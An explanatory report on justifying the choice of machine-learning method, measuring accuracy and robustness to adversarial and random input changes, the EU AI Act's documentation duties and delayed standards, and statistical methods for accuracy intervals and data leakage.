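# Justifying the choice of learning method and estimating robustness to small input changes

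## Accuracy, small input changes and stability

Machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A hospital that wants to sort tissue images, or a bank that wants to spot fraud, collects past cases with known answers, and an algorithm derives from them a procedure for answering new ones. Nobody can check that procedure line by line like ordinary code, so its developers have to explain why they chose one learning method over another, measure how often the outputs are right, and test whether the outputs hold when the inputs change trivially. Regulators and buyers increasingly ask for this evidence. Stability under trivial changes is often the hardest to show, because a very accurate system can fail on inputs that look, to a person, the same as ones it classifies correctly.

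### Models, training and accuracy

A *model* is a mathematical function that takes an input (an image, a text, a row of a table) and returns an output. *Training* produces the model. An algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs on the training examples are close to the known answers.

The *learning method* is the kind of algorithm that does this. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no splits. A *neural network* passes the input through a chain of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and applies a simple curve or cut-off to each sum. Many layers together can represent very complicated relationships, but the result is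 hard to interpret.

Neural networks learn using the *gradient*, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the error would grow or shrink if that parameter changed slightly. The training algorithm uses these rates to adjust all the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. The same calculation also works on the input if the parameters are held fixed. For each pixel of an image, the gradient then gives the direction in which a small change would increase the error.

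A *classifier* is a model that picks one class from a fixed list, usually with a confidence score. A model can do well on its training examples just by memorising them, so developers set aside some labelled cases, called the *test set*, before training. The model's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test cases that it classifies correctly.

An example with made-up numbers shows how clean accuracy is calculated. A classifier sorts the complaints a company receives into genuine and false. Its developer has kept back 1,000 complaints whose true status is known. The classifier gets 940 of them right and 60 wrong, so its clean accuracy is 94%.

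### What counts as a small change

A *perturbation* is a small change to an input that should not change the correct answer. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, separates "irrelevant" perturbations, which leave the true class unchanged, from "relevant" ones, which alter it. Deleting "never" from "I never received the parcel" is a small edit, but it may remove the complaint, in which case a classifier would be right to change its output.

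Developers therefore have to write down which changes they mean. The *perturbation set* is the set of changes that a system must withstand, and the *radius*, ε, is the largest change allowed under a stated distance measure.

For images, the usual rule is that every pixel value may move up or down by at most ε. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common radius for small colour photographs, 8/255, which is about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. These photographs are 32 pixels square with three colour channels, so each consists of 3,072 numbers, all of which may change at once. Another rule limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the choice of distance as part of the specification and warns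 that neither rule is a perfect model of human perception. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel makes no difference to a viewer, but it changes pixel values along sharp edges by far more than 8/255.

For text, the complaint classifier's perturbation set might contain every version of a complaint with at most two typing errors, making the radius two edits. If the set also contains rewordings, a person has to judge which ones keep the meaning, because no simple distance does so reliably. In tables, the natural source of small changes is measurement error. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 °C, the set can contain every version of a patient's record in which the temperature changes by up to 0.2 °C and all other entries stay the same.

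A claim of robustness also needs a tolerance. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define a model as robust if a specified range of input changes does not reduce its performance below a permitted level. They expect that tolerance to be much tighter for a system that supports clinical decisions than for a spam filter.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Researchers studied the deliberate manipulation of learning systems well before neural networks dominated the field. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the subject to a 2004 paper by Dalvi and colleagues, when the main concern was spam filtering. The subject gained wide attention about a decade later, through work on image classifiers.

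In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a well-performing network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Finding the exact minimum is hard, but an approximate search succeeded for every image they tried, on all the networks they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every altered image printed in the paper was classified as "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such inputs *adversarial examples*. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) recounts that Biggio and colleagues independently found the same phenomenon in 2013, in experiments on handwritten digits.

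Szegedy and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. When they instead applied changes found by search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, none were classified correctly.

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published what became the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers used the gradient to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value, then changed each one by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but GoogLeNet now labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

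Simple methods were also vulnerable to input changes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. When the images were changed within a large radius of 0.25, at which people can still read the digits easily, the error rate rose to 99%. A developer may have good reasons to pick a simpler learning method, but cannot assume that it will be stable.

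### Three questions about one model

These experiments pull apart three questions that people tend to run together when they call a system "reliable":

- How often is the model right on ordinary cases?
- How often does a typical small change alter its output?
- Can any allowed change alter its output?

Clean accuracy measures how often the model is right on ordinary cases. To measure the effect of typical small changes, a developer samples perturbations at random and calculates the *flip rate*, which is the share of cases whose output changes, and *perturbed accuracy*, which is the share of altered cases that the model gets right.

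In the worst-case measure, a test case counts as a success only if f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in the perturbation set, where f is the model, x the input and y the correct answer. The share of test cases that pass is the *robust accuracy*. Researchers cannot try every δ, so they run *attacks*, which are searches for a δ that makes the model fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the resulting figure is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

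A model's measured robustness can depend heavily on how its inputs are changed. In *PRBench*, a benchmark covering 229 trained models, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on small photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, it classified 94.85% of the test images correctly. For each correctly classified image, they drew 100 random perturbations within a radius of 8/255, and the answer stayed correct 97.64% of the time on average. Under the strongest attacks in the benchmark, accuracy was 0.0%. Salvatore and colleagues report almost the same figures for a larger network, with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

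Even extensive random testing can miss this weakness. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained separate networks to tell pairs of image classes apart. Median test accuracy was 95.80%, yet they found a successful attack for 89.96% of the test images. They then sampled 2,000 random changes around each vulnerable image, up to twice the size of the smallest attack they had found for it. At least one of these changes caused an error for only 0.17% of the vulnerable images. The share rose to 2.57% with changes up to five times the size of the smallest attack, and to 40.57% with changes up to ten times its size. Their explanation is that when inputs have thousands of dimensions, a random change has an exponentially small chance of pointing in a damaging direction.

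The source of the changes determines which question deserves the most weight. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built their tests around everyday disturbances instead of worst cases. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, argue that likelihood is the more practical measure for medical images, where blur and bad lighting are common. Their results show that typical changes can do considerable damage even without an attacker. A classifier of tissue images with 90.68% accuracy on clean images had an average probability of a correct answer of 62.84% under one kind of brightness change and 40.20% under motion blur.

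The argument for judging robustness by likely input changes is also weaker when someone benefits from an error. A person who files a false complaint has a strong incentive to reword it until it passes, which amounts to a crude search for the worst case.

### A stable answer can be wrong

*Stability* means that the output stays the same under the stated perturbations, whether or not it is correct. Measuring it requires no labels, because the developer only compares the model's outputs before and after the change. A complaint classifier that classified every complaint as "genuine" would have a flip rate of zero, so a useless model can get a perfect stability score.

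Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, show that robust error equals ordinary error plus *boundary error*. Robust error is the share of cases that are already wrong or that some allowed change can turn wrong. Boundary error is the share of cases that the model gets right but that lie within ε of the point where its output changes. In their toy example, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes perfectly has no ordinary error but a robust error of 100%, while one that always outputs "positive" has an ordinary and a robust error of 50%. The example is artificial because a step of size ε can change the true label, so the allowed changes include some that Liu would class as relevant. Some apparent conflicts between accuracy and robustness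 may therefore come from a radius that is too large.

If a two-class model's outputs flip at the same rate for right and wrong answers, its accuracy on perturbed inputs is A × S + (1 − A) × (1 − S), where A is its accuracy on clean inputs and S is the share of outputs that stay the same. Liu derives this relation for classifiers with no bias towards either class. Suppose a certain typo flipped one in ten of the invented complaint classifier's outputs. Of the 940 right answers, 94 would turn wrong, and of the 60 wrong answers, 6 would turn right, leaving 852 correct, or 85.2%. Real flip rates may differ between right and wrong answers, so a developer with labelled cases should count both kinds of flip directly.

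### Small changes and new circumstances

All of this concerns slightly altered versions of cases the system already handles. A larger shift in the kind of data it receives is a separate problem. Ben Braiek and Khomh give the example of a system that receives traffic-sign images from a region where it rarely snows, then images of the same signs in heavy snow. They also describe a hospital whose patient population changes or whose scanners differ from those that produced the training data. Some shifts are gradual, such as changes in economic conditions or social habits.

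If the company in the invented example started selling insurance, it would receive complaints about matters that appear nowhere in the training data. Adding typos to old complaints or rewording them would not reproduce these new ones. Passing a test of small changes is therefore no evidence that a model will work well for a new product or a new population. The distinction between a perturbation and a shift is not always clear, since heavy motion blur or snow can count as a strong perturbation or a mild shift. This is another reason for developers to state exactly what they tested.

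### What 940 out of 1,000 leaves open

The complaint classifier's 94% accuracy estimates how often it will be right on complaints like those in the test set. Its robust accuracy cannot be higher than 94%, because a perturbation set normally includes the unchanged input, but it could be as low as 0%. All 940 correctly classified complaints might stay correct under every typo and rewording in the perturbation set, or every one of them might have some harmless-looking version that changes the output.

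Comparing models only by their accuracy on unaltered images can lead a buyer to choose the less robust one. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and another on images that an attack had altered. The second model's accuracy on unaltered images was 83.83%, eleven points below the ordinary model's. Under the strongest attacks, however, it was still right on 46.34% of the test images, while the ordinary model scored zero.

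## What developers are asked to justify and declare

Buyers can compare the robustness of two systems only if developers report it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law amended in 2026, will require developers of *high-risk* systems to do so. Some of these systems are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring and police work. A private company's complaint classifier would probably fall outside that list. A similar system that police used to judge whether a reported robbery had happened might fall within it, because the list includes tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence.

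The Act places most duties on the *provider*, which puts the system on the market, and fewer on the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider has to write instructions for use for the deployer, and technical documentation for the authorities and bodies that check compliance. The Act does not oblige the provider to show the technical documentation to customers, so a deployer may never see evidence that appears only there.

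### Article 15: an "appropriate" level

The European Commission's online text of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle (paragraph 1). The Act gives no figure for what is appropriate, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with measurement institutes and other organisations (paragraph 2). In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used (paragraph 3).

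Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise within the system or its surroundings, particularly when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as a backup or a fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after release, providers must also eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. Such a loop would arise if a company retrained its complaint classifier on the classifier's own verdicts, because past mistakes would become training labels and the model would learn to repeat them.

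Paragraph 5 covers deliberate interference by "unauthorised third parties". Its list of threats includes tampering with the training data (*data poisoning*) and adversarial examples.

The Act therefore splits small input changes by their cause. A customer's typing error falls under paragraph 4, and a change that an attacker has searched for falls under paragraph 5. Random sampling can miss weaknesses that an attacker would easily find, so a provider that had only sampled random typos would have some evidence for paragraph 4 and almost none for paragraph 5.

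Some cases fit neither paragraph neatly. A person who rewords a false complaint until it passes is clearly writing an input to cause a mistake, but anyone may submit a complaint, so whether that person is "unauthorised" is debatable. A careful provider would test for this behaviour whichever paragraph applies.

Article 15 also contains no perturbation set, radius or tolerance. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because the same sentence has to cover both tumour-detection scanners and software that ranks job applicants, and a single threshold would suit neither. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, identifies this broad scope as a central challenge in implementing the Act. However, each provider then has to decide what "appropriate" means for its own product, and it has a commercial interest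 in choosing a lenient standard. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find legal shortcomings in these provisions.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) offers a way to make the duty more concrete. It treats robustness as dependent on context, so a claim has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which perturbations the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). The use case, the data and the type of model then determine which tests make sense. For the invented complaint classifier, a usable claim might be that accuracy stays above 90% when a complaint contains up to two typing errors. A claim that the classifier is "robust to noisy text" would be too vague because it specifies neither the aspect of performance nor the type and number of errors.

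### What the provider must tell the deployer

The instructions for use must cover robustness as well as accuracy, although Article 15(3) mentions only accuracy. In the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, which includes the 2026 amendments, point 3(b)(ii) requires the instructions to contain "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity". These must be levels that the provider has tested and validated and that the deployer can expect in use. The provider must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them.

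The wording is still weaker for robustness than for accuracy. The provider must disclose a level of robustness, but "its metrics", read literally, refers to accuracy, so the clause does not explicitly require the provider to name the robustness measure. Some providers may try to comply with a sentence such as "the system tolerates minor spelling errors". A deployer could probably not use such a sentence, and Article 13(2) requires the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", which is an argument for including a number and a description of the test.

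The duty to describe circumstances may be more useful in practice. The invented classifier's provider might know that accuracy falls when customers dictate their complaints by phone, because speech recognition introduces errors that written complaints rarely contain. This circumstance is foreseeable, so it belongs in the instructions even if the provider has no precise figure for the drop.

Other parts of Article 13, on performance for specific groups of people and specifications for the input data, apply only "when appropriate". An input specification can considerably limit a robustness claim. For example, if the instructions restrict the classifier to typed complaints in English, the provider's claim does not cover dictated or translated ones.

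Article 13 does not require providers to give a margin of error for the accuracy they declare. A provider could declare 94% for a system that got 94 out of 100 test cases right or for one that got 940 out of 1,000 right, although the second figure is much more reliable. The provider explains its choice of learning method in the technical documentation, but Article 13 does not require it to give the deployer that explanation.

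### What goes into the technical documentation

The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the contents of the technical documentation. Four of its points matter most here.

| Point in Annex IV | What the provider has to document |
|---|---|
| 2(b) | The general logic of the system and its algorithms; key design choices, with the rationale and assumptions; what the system optimises for; decisions about trade-offs |
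| 2(g) | Validation and testing procedures; the test data and their main characteristics; metrics for accuracy and robustness; test logs; dated and signed test reports |
| 3 | Capabilities and limitations, including overall expected accuracy and accuracy for specific people or groups |
| 4 | The appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific system |

Point 2(b) of Annex IV requires providers to give the rationale for key design choices. The choice of learning method is surely one of them, since the same point covers the logic of the algorithms. A provider that chose a neural network has to explain why, but does not have to show that it was the best available method, or even a better one than logistic regression. The word "appropriateness" appears only in point 4, under which the provider has to explain why accuracy, or some other metric, is a suitable way to judge the network.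 These requirements are narrower than a duty to prove that the algorithm is appropriate, which is how people sometimes summarise them.

Point 4 still constrains providers to some extent. If false complaints were very rare, a classifier that labelled every complaint "genuine" would be very accurate but would never catch a false one. A provider that reported only accuracy would struggle to justify that metric and would have to add another, such as the share of false complaints the system catches.

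Annex IV also does not explicitly require providers to list the methods they rejected. The closest requirement is the last part of point 2(b), which covers trade-offs in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements. A provider that chose between the two PRBench networks, one more accurate on unaltered images and the other more robust, would have to record the decision, because the Act requires both accuracy and robustness. A provider that trained only one model could argue that it had nothing to record because it had made no trade-off.

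The documentation must include robustness metrics, which fills the gap left by the wording of Article 13, but only for readers with access to the documentation. An authority can check which perturbations the provider tested and how many cases failed. A deployer who wants the same information may have to require it in the purchase contract.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026, amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cobalt. The high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026.

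The legislators gave delayed standards as one reason for the postponement. A *harmonised standard* is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to show how a product can meet a law. Once the Official Journal has cited the standard, a system that complies with it has a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission, public authorities then have to prove that the system does not comply. Without a standard, the provider has to justify the system's levels of accuracy and robustness entirely by itself.

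The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work on AI through a joint committee. According to European Parliament Research, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes these measures, which included a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts and were meant to make the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

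By October 2026, only one harmonised standard had completed the process. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286 in the Official Journal on 19 October. That standard covers the provider's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures and responsibilities. Providers still have no harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness.

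Accuracy and robustness have moved back to an earlier stage. They originally shared one draft, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). Its comment period ended on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. By July, the data sheet in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed Part 2 under a new title, "Transparency", and included no part on accuracy or robustness. On 4 August 2026, the German standards body, DIN, opened two projects, listed in its *AI trustworthiness framework* entries as Part 4, "Accuracy" (prEN 18229-4), and Part 5, "Robustness" (prEN 18229-5). The joint draft has almost certainly been split in two, and DIN lists no published text for either part.

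The change of number can easily mislead developers. DIN still lists Part 2 as "Accuracy and robustness", although the summary below that title describes transparency. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also refers readers of its non-binding robustness guide to the old joint draft.

A separate cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, covers adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err), data poisoning and other attacks, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry. The standards follow the same division as Article 15(4) and 15(5), so a provider that wants complete evidence on small input changes will need both standards. The cybersecurity draft is much further along than the other. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page shows that it went out for formal comment on 7 May 2026 and gives January 2027 as its publication date.

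If the robustness draft took the same eight months from formal comment to publication, it would have to go out for comment by about April 2027 to be ready before the first high-risk rules apply in December. The Commission would still have to review it before citing it in the Official Journal. This could all happen in time, but developers designing tests now cannot rely on it.

Under point 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe in detail how it met the requirements and list any other standards it used. International standards such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks could be used, but they do not bring a presumption of conformity. Even the finished European standards may leave much for the provider to decide. *Lost in Vagueness* points out that the Commission recognised in its request the need for a range of technical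 options suited to a system's purpose, but the planned standards, which aim to cover all sectors, did not yet contain that level of detail.

### Medical devices, aircraft and banks

Regulators in some sectors have gone further than the AI Act on particular points. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It mainly recommends that manufacturers describe the model's architecture, inputs and training process, and report its performance with confidence intervals, which show how far a figure could be off because the test set is limited. The draft also covers repeatability (whether the device gives consistent results when the same patient is measured again) and includes model evasion among the cybersecurity threats to consider.

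The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning distinguishes the stability of the *learning algorithm* from that of the *trained model*, which the AI Act does not do. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes to the training data produce nearly the same model, whereas the stability of a trained model concerns small changes to its inputs.

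The developer of the complaint classifier might need to test both the learning algorithm and the trained model. Suppose the developer removes 20 of the training complaints, trains again and finds that the new model disagrees with the old one on many test cases. The learning algorithm is then unstable, even if typing errors don't change either model's output. This matters when choosing a method, because some methods depend much more than others on the exact training examples. Testing one finished model on altered inputs would not reveal this instability. EASA also expects applicants to provide bounds on how much worse the model could perform on new data, and to verify the trained model under adverse conditions.

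US bank supervisors made the broadest demands about the choice of method. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from wrong or misused models. They asked banks to evaluate each model's "conceptual soundness". Under the guidance, developers should explain the merits and limitations of their methods, and published research and sound industry practice should generally support the design. The supervisors considered comparison with alternative theories and approaches a fundamental part of sound modelling. They also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which the bank makes small changes to inputs and checks that the outputs stay within an expected range. They considered a surprisingly large change in the output a possible sign of an unstable model.

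| Document | Reason for the method | Rejected alternatives | Accuracy with uncertainty | Tests with small input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as the rationale for key design choices | Only through trade-offs | Accuracy yes, uncertainty not explicitly | Robustness metrics and test reports, but no particular test |
| FDA draft guidance, 2025 | Mainly a description of the model | No explicit demand | Yes, with confidence intervals | Repeatability; evasion as a security threat |
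| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Yes, as part of selecting the model and algorithm | No explicit demand | Yes, through bounds on performance on new data | Yes, for the trained model |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Yes, as conceptual soundness | Yes | Yes, where the bank can estimate it | Yes, as sensitivity analysis |

Public auditors put their questions to the organisation that uses a system. The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a joint guide to auditing machine-learning algorithms. It directs auditors to examine the choice of algorithm, particularly when a government body has picked a hard-to-interpret model although a more transparent one might have worked. The French data protection authority, CNIL, has a self-assessment questionnaire for AI systems that also covers the choice of algorithm. Organisations fill it in voluntarily,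 so its value depends on how honest their answers are.

### Reasons invented afterwards

Developers who are required to justify their choice of learning method may come up with the reasons afterwards. Suppose a team picks a neural network because its engineers already know the software. Months later, whoever completes the technical documentation writes that the team chose the network because it handles free text better. That may be true, but nobody had checked it when the team made the choice.

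Defenders of such duties can reply that dated records and outside review make this harder. Annex IV partly supports them. Point 2(g) requires test logs and dated, signed reports, so an inspector can look for an early comparison between the network and a simpler model. If the logs contain no such comparison, the stated reason looks doubtful.

However, the requirement for a date and a signature applies to test reports, not to the rationale in point 2(b). The Act requires the documentation to exist before the system goes on the market, so a provider could write the rationale in the last week before launch and still comply. Outside review is also limited, because for most Annex III uses the provider does the conformity assessment itself. An authority can request the documentation later, but by then the system may have been in use for years. The reply is more convincing for medical devices, where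 FDA staff usually read the submission before the product goes on sale, and for banks, since the 2011 guidance called for critical review by people independent of the model's developers.

A justification written after the method was chosen can still be sound, because a comparison on fresh test cases can show at any time whether the method suits the task, whatever the team's original reason for choosing it. Selective reporting is a greater danger. A team already committed to a neural network can try several simpler models and several metrics, then report only the combination in which the network wins. A signature on the report would not expose this, but complete logs might. However, a provider that never tried a simpler method would have no logs of such a comparison, and Annex IV does not explicitly require it to try one.

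## Estimating accuracy and its uncertainty

The AI Act leaves it to providers to work out the accuracy figure they declare. Counting the correct answers on the test set is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when the developer splits the data and chooses which version of the model to keep.

### Splitting the data

A developer needs labelled data both to choose a model and to estimate its accuracy. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain why the estimate tends to be too high when the same cases are used for both. A model chosen for its good results on certain cases probably owes some of those results to luck, which will not carry over to new cases.

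Developers therefore usually split the data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, compare versions of it on a *validation set*, and run the best one on the test set once. Suppose the company in the invented example has 5,000 labelled complaints and keeps 1,000 for the test. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate but leave fewer complaints to learn from.

*Cross-validation* makes better use of the other 4,000 complaints. The developer divides them into five parts of 800, trains on four parts and scores the model on the fifth. The developer repeats this until each part has been used once for scoring, then averages the five scores. Once the choices are final, the developer trains again on all 4,000 complaints and runs that model on the test set. This final test is still necessary because the cross-validation average is also too high if the developer used it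 to pick the best of many versions.

The same problem arises if the developer picks the version that does best on the test set. If 20 versions of the complaint classifier all had a true accuracy of 94% and their errors were independent, the best would score about 95.4% on average, purely by luck. Real versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to measure how much choosing settings on the test data inflates reported accuracy. In each round they tried 30 random settings for one type of network, then compared the setting that did best on the test data with the one that did best on validation data. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, choosing on the test data raised the reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points.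 On a language task with fewer than 2,800 examples in total, it added 1.3 to 2.8 points.

The researchers consider the practice fairly harmless when every model in a comparison is treated the same way. This reasoning doesn't apply to a provider that declares a single figure to a buyer, because the bias always makes the figure too high. The experiment also tested only random settings, and a developer who studied individual test errors and fixed them one by one could inflate the figure much more.

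### When one class is rare

Accuracy can mislead even if the developer made no choices using the test set. If 50 of the 1,000 test complaints were false, a rule that labels every complaint "genuine" would be more accurate than the invented classifier.

| | Always "genuine" | Invented classifier |
|---|---|---|
| False complaints flagged (out of 50) | 0 | 40 |
| Genuine complaints flagged by mistake (out of 950) | 0 | 50 |
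| Accuracy | 95% | 94% |
| Precision | undefined | 40/90 = 44% |
| Recall | 0% | 40/50 = 80% |

*Recall* is the share of false complaints that the classifier flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged complaints that are false. The classifier finds most of the false complaints, but more than half of the complaints it flags are honest. That may be acceptable if an employee reads every flagged complaint, but probably not if the company automatically refuses a refund.

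Precision also depends on how common false complaints are. If only 10 in 1,000 were false and the classifier made errors at the same rates, its precision would drop to about 13%. A provider that tested on an artificial mix in which half the complaints were false would report a far higher precision than the deployer would see.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer sets a threshold above which a complaint counts as false. Lowering the threshold raises recall but flags more genuine complaints. *AUC* ("area under the curve") summarises performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the share of genuine complaints that the classifier flags by mistake. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen false complaint scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC does not guarantee good precision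 or recall at the threshold the company uses.

### From 940 right answers to an interval

Another 1,000 complaints would probably not have produced exactly 940 right answers. The *standard error* measures how much the accuracy figure typically varies from one test set to another. If p is the share of right answers and n is the number of independent cases, the formula is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

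The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single answer scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root converts the result to the units of accuracy. For the invented classifier, √(0.94 × 0.06/1,000) is about 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error with every score. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin for a 95% confidence interval. Here the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 92.5% to 95.5%. If the developer repeated the test with many fresh sets of complaints, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true accuracy. Halving the margin would take four times as many cases.

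The interval matters most when a model must reach a minimum accuracy. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) note in *Beyond Point Estimates* that organisations increasingly use test results to decide whether a model meets a required standard, although accuracy is typically reported as a single number. If a contract required 93%, the classifier's 94% would look like a pass, but its true accuracy could easily be 92.5%.

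The uncertainty is much greater for subgroups. Suppose 100 of the test complaints concern damaged goods, and the classifier gets 94 of them right. The accuracy is still 94%, but the interval now runs from 89.3% to 98.7%. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, which is less reliable with so few errors. The Clopper–Pearson method, which uses exact probabilities, gives 87.4% to 97.8%. If the classifier got all 100 right, the formula would give a standard error of zero, while Clopper–Pearson would put the lower limit at about 96.4%.

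A rare class causes the same difficulty. The classifier's recall of 80% is based on only 50 false complaints, so its interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, give a real example of a model for predicting civil wars with a reported AUC of 0.85. Its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the interval they calculated ran from 0.66 to 0.95.

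### Several cases from one person or document

The formula assumes that cases are independent, which is often untrue. One customer may send five complaints in the same unusual style, and the classifier may get all five wrong for the same reason. Suppose the 1,000 test complaints came from 200 customers who wrote five each, and all 60 errors came from 12 of them. The test would then contain only 200 independent observations, and the interval would widen to between 90.7% and 97.3%.

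Real data usually lie between full independence and this extreme. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which adjust for how similar the results within each group are. The developer subtracts the average from each result, multiplies these differences for every pair of cases in the same group, and adds up the products. Two errors on the same customer's cases add a lot to this total, while one right and one wrong answer reduce it slightly. The developer then divides the total by n², adds the square of the ordinary standard error, and takes the square root.

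The correction can be large. When Miller applied it to the results of Anthropic's language models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages, but grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. A developer therefore cannot guess the size of the correction without calculating it.

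Language models add another source of variation because they may answer the same question differently each time. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-3, a document on evaluation statistics. The announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for which questions happened to be in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

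A deployer normally cares about generalized accuracy, since its own cases will not be in the test. The simple formula gives a valid interval for this accuracy, and asking each question several times can narrow the interval. NIST also tried a more complex statistical model on results from 22 language models. This method estimates the difficulty of each question and gives narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions about the data.

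### Data leakage

*Data leakage* occurs when information that would not be available in real use makes a model look better in testing. Suppose the complaint records include a field called "refund refused", which staff fill in after investigating. A classifier that used this field would do very well on old complaints but lose much of that accuracy on new ones, where the field would still be empty.

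Kapoor and Narayanan describe eight types of leakage. Many of them come from mixing training and test data, for instance when the same record appears in both or a developer fills in missing values using the whole dataset. Other types involve inputs that reveal the answer. In one study, the inputs to a model for predicting high blood pressure included whether patients were taking drugs for it. Leakage also occurs when the test cases do not represent the intended use. In a study of tissue images, pictures of the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets, although the model was meant for new patients.

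To find out how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had checked published work in their own fields. In their 2023 article, they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields at its last update in May 2024.

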